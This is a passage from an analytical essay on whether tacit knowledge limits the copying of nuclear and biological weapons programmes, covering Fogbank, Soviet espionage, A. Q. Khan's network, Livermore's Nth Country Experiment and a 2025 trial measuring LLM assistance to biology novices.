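They also suspect that tacit knowledge matters less in moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Four countries are known to have done so after the United States, and three of them did it faster than the Americans had.

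After these concessions, "uninvented" seems too strong a word. The remaining claim is close to Dennis's view that missing skill slows a programme down. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They argue that if rebuilding took long enough, other countries might detect it before the builders finished, which would make disarmament less dangerous than people suppose.

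Nobody has checked the claim over two generations, but the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Older interviewees recalled that designers came to trust their calculations more during this break, particularly after some senior staff had left. One remembered people starting "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of aging on weapons. The break had hidden this error, although nobody had lost the ability to build a bomb. A thief who could not test his own work might make similar errors without finding out.

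The United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an ethnographic study of Los Alamos, examines what the laboratory lost as a result. Toward the end of the Cold War, designing, building and testing an experimental device took between six months and five years. Newcomers learned the work by taking part in this cycle with experienced colleagues. When testing stopped, the laboratory lost its usual way of training people, even though it still had its files and many of its experts.

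After it stopped nuclear testing, the United States still had to certify each year that its weapons would work. From 1995 it did this through a programme of computer simulation, smaller experiments and analysis of data from old tests. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) divides the history of weapons science into "charismatic", "routine" and "virtual" periods. One problem he describes is how to use modern physics to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that the laboratories had kept in filing cabinets for years.

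These studies suggest that the end of testing does not lead to a simple loss of skill. McNamara's account supports the view that designers learned by doing, but it also describes an institution trying to develop other ways of knowing whether its weapons work. It is hard to establish without tests whether people trained in those ways are as good as the old designers. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last. A country would also have to dismantle the institutions that support the weapons and change what the weapons mean to people. On this view, closing the organisation that would replace retiring experts matters more than the retirements themselves.

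### Fogbank

The United States lost much of its ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government keeps the material's nature and purpose secret. The country made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped production and later dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility. Its attempt to recover the ability to make Fogbank is easier to examine than the loss of a whole weapons programme.

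In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left.

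NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank that would be cheaper and easier to make. It dropped the idea partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident it could make a material it had made before. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late.

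The extra cost came to $69 million, but only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for work on a substitute, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited. The total can therefore give an exaggerated idea of what the lost skill cost.

GAO mainly blames poor management. The schedule for the new plant was unrealistic, and officials disagreed about which safety rules applied to it. NNSA also stopped using the pilot plant for a time because it had moved the money to other programmes. When work there resumed, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, which they needed to know before starting full production. GAO notes that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead.

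The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, took this as evidence of mismanagement rather than missing expertise, but the two explanations are compatible. The Center's introduction to *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reports NNSA's statement that it had been making the material successfully since spring 2008, roughly two years after the plant opened. That is about as long as NNSA had originally allowed for relearning. Bad management used up that time, but the agency had needed it because it no longer knew how to make Fogbank reliably.

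Fogbank comes fairly close to what the argument about tacit knowledge predicts. Production failed even after the new plant was running, and the failures stopped after further practice and investigation. However, the new plant's equipment may have caused some of the failures.

NNSA denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank, and said that any new production line for a complex material would have had such difficulties. But it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the task harder. The admission is more persuasive than the denial because the agency had no obvious reason to make it unless it was true. In the same year, Los Alamos published an article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*.

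The agency's critics had interests too. In *Curating the Stockpile*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico complains that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads. In the group's view, the Los Alamos article showed that the government only had to give restarting production some priority. The group also quotes the phrase "It's the impurity, stupid!" about the technical cause. If an impurity did make the difference, it would be an example of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, because people who write down a process list the ingredients they mean to use and may leave out one they don't know is there.

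The Fogbank case is some evidence that a thief would struggle to use stolen documents. A thief who copied NNSA's files in the late 1990s would have had no better records than NNSA, and would have lacked its pilot plant, its remaining staff, and its old warheads containing the finished material. Even with these advantages, NNSA needed a long period of practice. But its records were poor, so the case doesn't show how a thief would do with good ones.

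The B61 bomb needed another material that NNSA no longer made. An attempt to produce a substitute failed, but the agency took the original material from bombs it was dismantling. Finished objects can sometimes make up for a lost skill, but only until the supply runs out. More than a decade after the Fogbank trouble, GAO's *Action Needed to Address the W80-4 Warhead Program's Schedule Constraints* (2020) still listed restarting dormant production among the risks to another warhead programme.

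### Biological weapons programmes

Researchers have also interviewed people who once worked on biological weapons. In her *International Security* article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such programmes depend heavily on how managers organise the work and on the social environment, both of which can help knowledge spread among the staff or stop it from spreading. She finds the same constraints in large state programmes and in smaller ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo.

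Her later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and on archives. It concludes that development has been slow and expensive and has rarely produced the expected results, however much a programme spent. According to one blogger's summary, *Book review*, the main reason was organisational: programmes failed to keep their tacit knowledge or share it effectively, so a group could spend time on a problem that colleagues elsewhere had already solved.

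This matters for theft because stolen documents have to reach the people who need them, and secrecy can prevent that. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a programme further restricts the flow of knowledge. A government that wants to conceal a theft may tell its engineers very little about where their instructions came from, which makes it harder for them to judge whether a puzzling detail is a mistake or should be followed exactly.

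Kathleen Vogel examined a former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that weapons scientists might take their expertise to other countries. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* concludes that a militarily useful capability cannot be reduced to "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Part of the capability was the accumulated experience of the people who had worked there. This suggests that moving documents or equipment to another site would not transfer all of it. Hiring one scientist might not supply the missing experience either, because if it was spread across several teams, each person would have only a part.

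In *Bioweapons proliferation*, Vogel argues that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are not good enough to assess this threat or to design policies against it. The complaint is reasonable, because an official learns little from hearing that weapons scientists have tacit knowledge if nobody can say which scientists have the important skills or how many of them would have to move together.

Researchers also have to rely more on interviews when studying biological weapons than nuclear ones, because outsiders knew so little at the time. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, much of what is now known about the American and Soviet programmes emerged only after 1991. Outsiders had very little information from 1972 until the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected in 1989. Researchers therefore have fewer independent records to check against what former staff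 remember.

Former staff may also have reasons to favour particular explanations. A scientist whose project failed may prefer to blame the managers, and one looking for work has reason to say that the recipe is useless without him. Their accounts may still be true. The disappointing results of well-funded programmes are good evidence that money and equipment were not enough, but we cannot learn from interviews how much better an outsider would have done with a complete set of documents.

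## Histories of nuclear programmes that copied others

Every country that has set out to build nuclear weapons since 1945 has known that it could be done, and several have had much more help than that. Soviet spies sent home papers from Los Alamos, and Britain had scientists who had worked there. A. Q. Khan took drawings from the Netherlands to Pakistan and later sold a package of nuclear technology to Libya. Iraq sought equipment abroad. If lack of skill were copiers' main obstacle, those with experienced people should have finished first, and papers or machinery alone should have made little difference.

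| Copier | What it received | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Documents from Fuchs and other spies | 1941–1949 | First test in August 1949 |
| Britain | Veterans of Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but no American help after 1946 | 1946–1952 | First test in October 1952 |
| Livermore | Everything Los Alamos had written down | 1952–1955 | First two tests failed; first success in March 1955 |
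| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and, reportedly, a Chinese weapon design | 1974–1998 | First tests in May 1998 |
| Libya | Designs and machinery from Khan's network | 1997–2003 | Gave up with no working plant |
| Iraq | Advanced equipment | 1981–1991 | Produced no weapons-grade uranium |

### Soviet spies and the first Soviet bomb

The first important document, a report by a British committee, reached Moscow in October 1941. The committee had concluded that a uranium bomb was possible and could be ready within a few years. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nobody in Moscow acted on the report. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the information was too good. Stalin did not order even a small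 bomb project until September 1942. Beria could not judge the report from its contents, but the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could. After reading it that autumn, Kurchatov wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought, and that the report was clearly the work of very good physicists.

Fuchs was at Los Alamos from 1944. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union key information about how to detonate the bomb and a sketch of its components and important dimensions. Historians had long known of three Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project when two historians identified a fourth, named Seborer, in 2019. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that the two historians were still waiting for files that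 would show what his work had been. So we may not yet know everything the spies took.

Kurchatov wrote that espionage let his project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. But he couldn't tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he passed on what he had learned as suggestions at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did their own research. They must have repeated some work the Americans had already done. This took extra time but also gave them practice, so on the tacit-knowledge view the time was not all wasted.

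For most of the war the Soviet project remained a laboratory effort. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945, and that May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved in some way. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. That left about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory and all the plants that made nuclear material.

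The Soviet programme's most urgent problem was getting uranium, and a sketch of the American bomb could not have helped with that. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough, and it found the large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. Before then, a search party had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Yulii Khariton, the Soviet counterpart of Oppenheimer, recalled Kurchatov saying that this find had saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor.

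### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, it could have done so without intelligence about the American bomb by 1951 or 1952, roughly five and a half to seven years after Hiroshima. If those estimates are right, the stolen papers cut the time by between a quarter and a little under half. The same article gives Holloway's view more loosely, as a saving of months or even years.

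Historians can only judge how the Soviet project would have gone without espionage, and it is hard to say what that scenario should leave out. Holloway points out that the Soviet Union already had a strong physics community. Before the German invasion stopped their work in 1941, two of its members had calculated how much material a bomb would need. The same physicists would have been available without the spies. But Stalin's 1942 order to begin the project followed an intelligence report about German work on a bomb, so espionage helped to start the Soviet work as well as guide it.

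American officials had expected the Soviet bomb even later. According to Houghton, their consensus put the earliest probable date at 1953, which was wrong by almost four years. The error should not be attributed entirely to Fuchs, because the Americans could also have underestimated Soviet physicists or the amount of uranium that a determined search would find. In December 1945 General Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies.

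Stolen papers could save two years even if mining and construction took up most of the effort, most likely because one group designed the weapon while a much larger one produced the material for it. The bomb had to wait for whichever group finished last. With Fuchs's sketch, the designers, who might otherwise have finished last, could have had a design ready while the plants were still being built.

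The papers might instead have saved time on the plants, by showing Soviet managers which methods of making the material to avoid. But Holloway says that the Soviet Union, like the United States, tried every method at once, so its leaders do not seem to have used the intelligence to drop many of them. A lack of skill in the plants is also more likely to have delayed the bomb than a lack of skill in the design office. The Soviet government evidently thought it needed experienced people there, since it brought in about 200 Germans to work on enriching uranium and other parts of the project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure in the plant that made uranium metal and became the only German to receive the country's highest honour for work on the bomb.

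None of these Germans had built a nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union had no complete American bomb to take apart, though it had had complete American bombers. Its copy still worked at the first test, which shows that stolen weapon designs can be useful without the designers. The test is weaker evidence against the claim that missing skill causes delay, because the Soviet team had four years of well-funded practice beforehand.

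The time the Soviet Union took to copy the American bomb depends on the starting date, which writers can choose to suit their argument. The Soviet bomb took seven years from Stalin's order in 1942, but about four from 1945. The Americans took less than four years from Roosevelt's first approval in October 1941 to their first test. The copy therefore took either nearly twice as long as the original or about the same time.

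### Britain and Livermore

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, who returned to work for the British until his arrest in 1950. Dennis observes that both countries began with Fuchs as a source, but the Soviet Union had only his documents. If experienced people were what was scarce, Britain should have tested a bomb well before the Soviet Union. It tested its first in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union did.

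The obvious reason is that Britain devoted far less to the project. It had no equivalent of Stalin's hundreds of thousands of workers, and its government did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947. Even from then, it took nearly six years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had ended American help, and the veterans had worked in a design laboratory, so they had little experience of running plutonium factories. Britain also changed the design slightly because it feared that a weapon might arm itself in flight. Dennis thinks that Britain too had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge. That may be so, but the comparison suggests that having the factories matters more than having a few of the right people. We can't tell from it how long Britain would have taken without the veterans.

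Livermore had the Los Alamos files, and the United States already produced nuclear material in quantity when the laboratory opened, so its designers did not have to wait for mines or reactors. A shortage of material, a common explanation for slow progress in programmes that copy others, therefore does not apply to Livermore. Its first two tests still failed, which Dennis treats as an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon without having done it before.

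But Livermore was hardly a copier, since it chose new designs, materials and techniques. The Soviet team, which followed the American design, succeeded the first time, as did the British, who made only a modest change. Documents may be a good guide only to the design they describe, since a designer who departs from them has to judge what each change will do. That would fit what the weapons designers told interviewers about judgement. But three cases are too few to show this, and the veterans at Los Alamos might also have failed with the same new designs. Livermore does provide a rough upper limit on how long well-supplied novices need to make a copy, since its novices had a successful test in March 1955, less than three years after the laboratory opened, while attempting something harder.

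### Khan's drawings in Pakistan

In the early 1970s A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that had contracts with a partner in Urenco, a European consortium developing gas centrifuges. These machines spin at high speed to enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that he gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and that he learned about the technology from scientists who had pioneered it. Pakistan therefore got both the drawings he took and the benefit of his time among people who built such machines.

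According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan took, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan often could not make or buy exactly what the Dutch had used, and someone who doesn't know the reason for a dimension can't tell whether it is safe to change.

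Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge of its own but dropped it for Khan's design. It then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to suit, which caused further delay. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that the Pakistani centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple ones by themselves. If that comparison is fair, Pakistan would have done better without the theft, but it may not be quite fair, because Khan's machine was more ambitious than the simple ones and some of the countries in the average may have had better workshops than Pakistan.

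A lack of skill was also only one of Pakistan's problems. It couldn't make many of the parts itself, so it bought them through a network of foreign suppliers that was easy to disrupt. Its uranium and plutonium programmes competed in ways that harmed both, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis, who relies on news reports for this, thinks the help did little to speed up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the weapon. That would be striking evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, since Pakistan, unlike other copiers, would have had both the design and the material. But outsiders don't know when Pakistan could first have assembled a working bomb, so they can't tell how much the help sped up the programme. Pakistan did not test its weapons until May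 1998, a few weeks after India had tested, but a government can hold a weapon for years before it has a political reason to test it.

### Khan's customers

Khan later sold to other countries what he had taken and developed. In a television address in February 2004, quoted in Clary's *Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, he admitted that many of the reported deals had taken place at his "behest". Montgomery thinks that on balance Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual view that it sped it up.

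Libya's most serious attempt at a nuclear weapons programme began in 1997, when its representatives met Khan and an associate about buying a complete centrifuge plant. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, Khan provided designs and specifications, while most of the hardware came from his contacts in other countries. Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Inspectors found many of the items still in their packing crates, and a 2005 American government report said that Libya had been unable to "put them together and make them work".

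The crates may show that Libya had the documents and the machines but nobody who knew what to do with them. Khan himself complained that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. But there are other possible explanations. Some of the parts Khan's customers received were used or broken. Libya may also never have had a complete set to assemble, since deliveries were still under way in October 2003, when a ship carrying centrifuge parts was intercepted. Montgomery also suggests that Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, wanted the programme at least partly as a bargaining chip, in which case he had little reason to hurry.

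Khan's other customers did better with similar goods. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and moved quickly to make the parts itself, which it was probably doing by 2009. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a new design until 2009. The documents had much the same origin in each case, so the recipients themselves must largely explain the difference. Even North Korea gained less time than one might suppose, because its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, which it produced without Khan's centrifuges.

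Copying also made these programmes easier for other governments to detect and disrupt. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies that knew one programme could recognise purchases for another. American and British agencies had learned of his shipments to Libya by 2000, and they tracked the cargo seized in 2003 from the factory. Knowing the shared design later helped those who sabotaged Iran's plant. Foreign interference therefore caused some of the delay that might otherwise be attributed to the engineers' lack of skill.

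### Iraq's well-equipped failure

Iraq's attempt began in earnest in 1981, after Israel bombed its unfinished reactor. Saddam Hussein released his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over the next ten years. International inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War were shocked by how many large, well-equipped secret facilities they found, but Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

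Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames the problems of Iraq's nuclear programme on Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who took it over in the mid-1980s. Kamel made scientists compete, so they duplicated work. When progress seemed slow, he demanded changes of method that made earlier work nearly worthless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was frightened and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first run.

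Hibbs (2013), summarising Hymans's book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, adds that Kamel abruptly switched Iraq from the enrichment method it had been working on to centrifuges. To make up for lost time, he bought equipment on the black market, which drew foreign attention. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, he ordered a crash programme to make one bomb from reactor fuel Iraq already had. That programme had also badly stalled by the end of the war.

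Hymans thinks that a motivated and professional team could probably have used Iraq's equipment to build a bomb within a couple of years. If he is right, Iraq had the equipment it needed, but it is not clear whether it lacked good management or skill. Obeidi estimated that a single working centrifuge would take two years, which suggests that his team had a lot to learn. Kamel's deadline left them too little time to learn it, so the programme's lack of skill in 1991 was partly a result of how he managed it.

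### Montgomery, Kemp and Hymans

Scholars disagree about what held these programmes back. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argues that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly, and that they lacked tacit knowledge. In a passage quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva, he writes that buyers clustered around a few experienced sellers partly because of the "difficulty of passing on the tacit knowledge". On this account, a government that wants to stop the trade should concentrate on sellers such as Pakistan. But the clustering may have a simpler explanation, which is that Khan was making money and did not want his customers to become sellers themselves.

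His later essay gives tacit knowledge a smaller role, as one of eight obstacles inside the receiving country. Others include bad governance, weak motivation and the inability to make parts at home. This is a more believable explanation of the delays Khan's customers faced than a lack of skill alone, but it makes it harder to say how much of the delay an experienced engineer working there would have prevented.

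Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He examines the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and argues that nearly any state could now build a basic one without foreign help. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". These teams had no stolen drawings or visiting experts. If they could succeed in two years on average, neither secrecy nor lack of skill can have been much of a barrier to building these centrifuges.

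By his account, what happened to centrifuges resembles what happened to PCR. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, when making one required the best tools of the day. Ordinary engineering then improved, and by the 1980s much of the necessary precision was available to any country with a reasonable industry. Other industries had developed the skill for their own reasons, and a new team could draw on it without learning it from earlier centrifuge builders.

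A state with one working centrifuge is still far from having a plant full of them, and further from having a bomb. Kemp also makes an exception in *3 Questions*, where he told MIT News that states still have to know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been limited by their own institutions.

That exception largely reconciles Kemp with Montgomery, because they were looking at different countries. A state that can develop a centrifuge at home has little need of Khan's help. Most of his customers could not, or were not confident that they could, and Montgomery himself notes that countries that seek help are often the worst placed to use it. Judging from Khan's customers therefore overstates the skill barrier for a typical industrial country, while judging from Kemp's successful teams, which included countries like Italy and Sweden,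 understates it for Libya.

Hymans compares how long whole nuclear weapons programmes took. Seven countries began dedicated projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that have begun since, three had succeeded by 2012, after about seventeen years on average, six had failed, and Iran's case was undecided. Information about nuclear technology spread throughout this period, so access to documents cannot have determined the pace.

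Hymans also considers other explanations for the slowdown in later nuclear programmes. Treaty controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. Air strikes have a mixed record, and the one on Iraq in 1981 made Saddam more determined. Poverty does not explain the slowdown either, because China succeeded during a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Hymans concludes that later programmes suffered because rulers bullied their scientists, whereas earlier rulers had let theirs work as professionals. Hibbs recounts that in China a gifted organiser named Nie Rongzhen was free to run the project, which produced a bomb after about five years.

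The figures show that something changed, but the seventeen-year average is based on only three countries, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The two groups also differed in more than their managers. Many capable countries built their bombs early or decided against having them, so the later starters were on the whole weaker in industry and education too. China had Soviet advisers in the 1950s, so its success might be as good an argument for experienced teachers as for good management.

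The Soviet programme also seems to contradict Hymans's claim that coercive management leads to failure. Its scientists worked among informers, under threat of repression, for the head of the secret police. Hymans replies, quoting Holloway, that the physicists kept their autonomy inside the police state. This may well be true, but a critic will ask how to recognise such autonomy without already knowing whether the bomb worked. North Korea is also hard to reconcile with his argument. He cited its poor tests of 2006 and 2009 as signs of a badly run programme, but in 2017 it tested a far more powerful weapon.

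### Where the skill came from

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Instead they educated scientists at home, sent some of them abroad to train in civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them back to teach others. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. There was no mass exodus of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states, though Western governments spent years worrying about one. There were exceptions, and Dennis mentions reports that Iran hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make one kind of component.

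This is what we should expect if people pass on skills better than documents do, and it means that a programme can get much of what it needs without stealing anything or hiring a bomb maker. The pattern is not conclusive, because every technical programme needs educated staff, and countries with good universities are also more likely to have good factories. But it helps to explain why documents helped Kurchatov so much more than Qaddafi, since the Soviet physicists already had most of the knowledge surrounding the parts they were missing.

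Hiring an expert also requires some knowledge of the subject. After the Second World War, Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he realised his mistake only when foreign scientists laughed at the claim. Hymans describes Richter as part con man and part madman. Like Beria, who had wrongly distrusted the British report, Perón could not judge the science himself.

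### What so few cases can settle

The fourteen countries on Kemp's list disprove the claim that nobody can build a centrifuge without a teacher, and one clear case would have been enough. Failures are much harder to use as evidence. Libya had too little skill, but its deliveries were also incomplete, its motives were doubtful and foreign agencies were watching its purchases. Any one of these might have been enough to make its programme fail. With only six programmes and at least as many possible causes, we cannot work out how much each cause contributed, however carefully historians describe the programmes.

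Comparisons between two programmes help a little, especially where the copiers had similar material. North Korea and Libya dealt with the same supplier but got different results, so the drawings alone can't have determined the outcome. But the two countries differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't separate the effects of skill, industrial capacity and political will.

More can be learned from specific failures inside a programme, and the best example is from Iran. Carrigan describes how Iran's engineers had all the materials they needed and plenty of information about centrifuges, yet a significant number of their machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to an ordinary habit of the technicians who assembled the parts, which someone with experience could have warned them about in a sentence.

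This is the kind of failure that the argument about tacit knowledge predicts. The equipment was in order, and an experienced engineer would have known what was causing the failures. Carrigan estimates the loss at a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. Histories of whole programmes never give such an estimate for a single missing skill. A programme might run into dozens of such problems, and the weeks could then add up to years. Nobody has published a list of these problems for any of these countries, and Libya could not supply one because its team left the machines in their crates and never ran into them.

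## Experiments that gave people documents but no teacher

Experimenters can supply the equipment, keep experienced people away and see how far participants get, whereas historians cannot rerun Libya's programme with a complete set of parts or Iraq's with a better manager. Livermore tried a version of such an experiment in the 1960s with three physicists and a library, and a non-profit organisation tried another in 2025 with 153 beginners in a working biology laboratory.

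### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing of weapons work could design a credible atomic bomb from unclassified sources. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts, unsure how many more would follow, had started to write about an "Nth country". In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published declassified records of the experiment but notes that we still know little about why Livermore's managers approved it.

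David Dobson and David Pipkorn were recent PhDs with one-year appointments at the laboratory. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use Livermore's computers and ask for ordinary technical help, but they had to work only from unclassified information. They still needed security clearances, because American law would treat any bomb they designed as secret.

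The organisers let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons designer's reaction to an idea might reveal whether it was good or bad. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the final report, mentioned "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as well-known ways of leaking information.

Of the two kinds of bomb dropped in 1945, they chose to design the harder one, partly because it appealed to them more. Two critics pointed out that a government in a hurry might have chosen differently. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. Nobody told them whether it would have worked until they had finished briefing officials around the country, when Frank said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

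### What a paper design leaves out

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people can learn to design a bomb only from weapons designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought that a newcomer needed five years to become useful, even with experienced colleagues. Dobson and Selden designed a bomb in less time without such colleagues, but it was too big for a missile, and the interviewees had much more sophisticated weapons in mind.

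Nobody built the device the physicists designed. They assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and enough plutonium. According to their report, a typical plutonium facility would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The drawings reportedly had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but American weapons plants had found their own specifications too inexact to follow without practice. To learn whether a new workshop would have the same trouble, Livermore would have had to ask one to make the parts.

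Nautilus's *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. That is fair for designing a bomb, but producing and machining plutonium also take know-how, and the experiment did not test whether three physicists could have acquired it from a library.

The physicists also had advantages that a small country might lack. By Nautilus' account, they could describe a test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. If so, they got reliable answers without having to run the tests, which is a good part of what a teacher provides. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year and extended the appointments when it took longer, so the team was unlikely to fail by being slow. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and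 put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

If good physicists could work out a usable design from the open literature in three person-years, then stealing one in 1967 would have saved roughly that much work, a small part of the cost of a weapons programme. Fuchs's sketch was more useful in 1945, when most of that literature did not yet exist. Frank told the officials he briefed that a "purloined set of official blueprints" might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. His own experiment complicates that view, because Dobson and Selden acquired enough understanding without a teacher.

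### 153 beginners at the bench

The biology trial tested whether people could do the physical work, which Livermore had left out. Participants attempted the kind of laboratory tasks that scientists use to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would help beginners with this work. The question had become pressing because several AI companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that models they released in 2025 would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards to those models for this reason (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

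Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They received no training except in safety. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked email and messaging.

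The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Four participants with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

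The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it.

| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
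| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who know this work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They underestimated how much a beginner would miss without an expert's help. They may have stopped noticing how much they know, as Collins's laser builders had. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other forecasters could be chance.

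### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for a precise comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36 per cent of the time.

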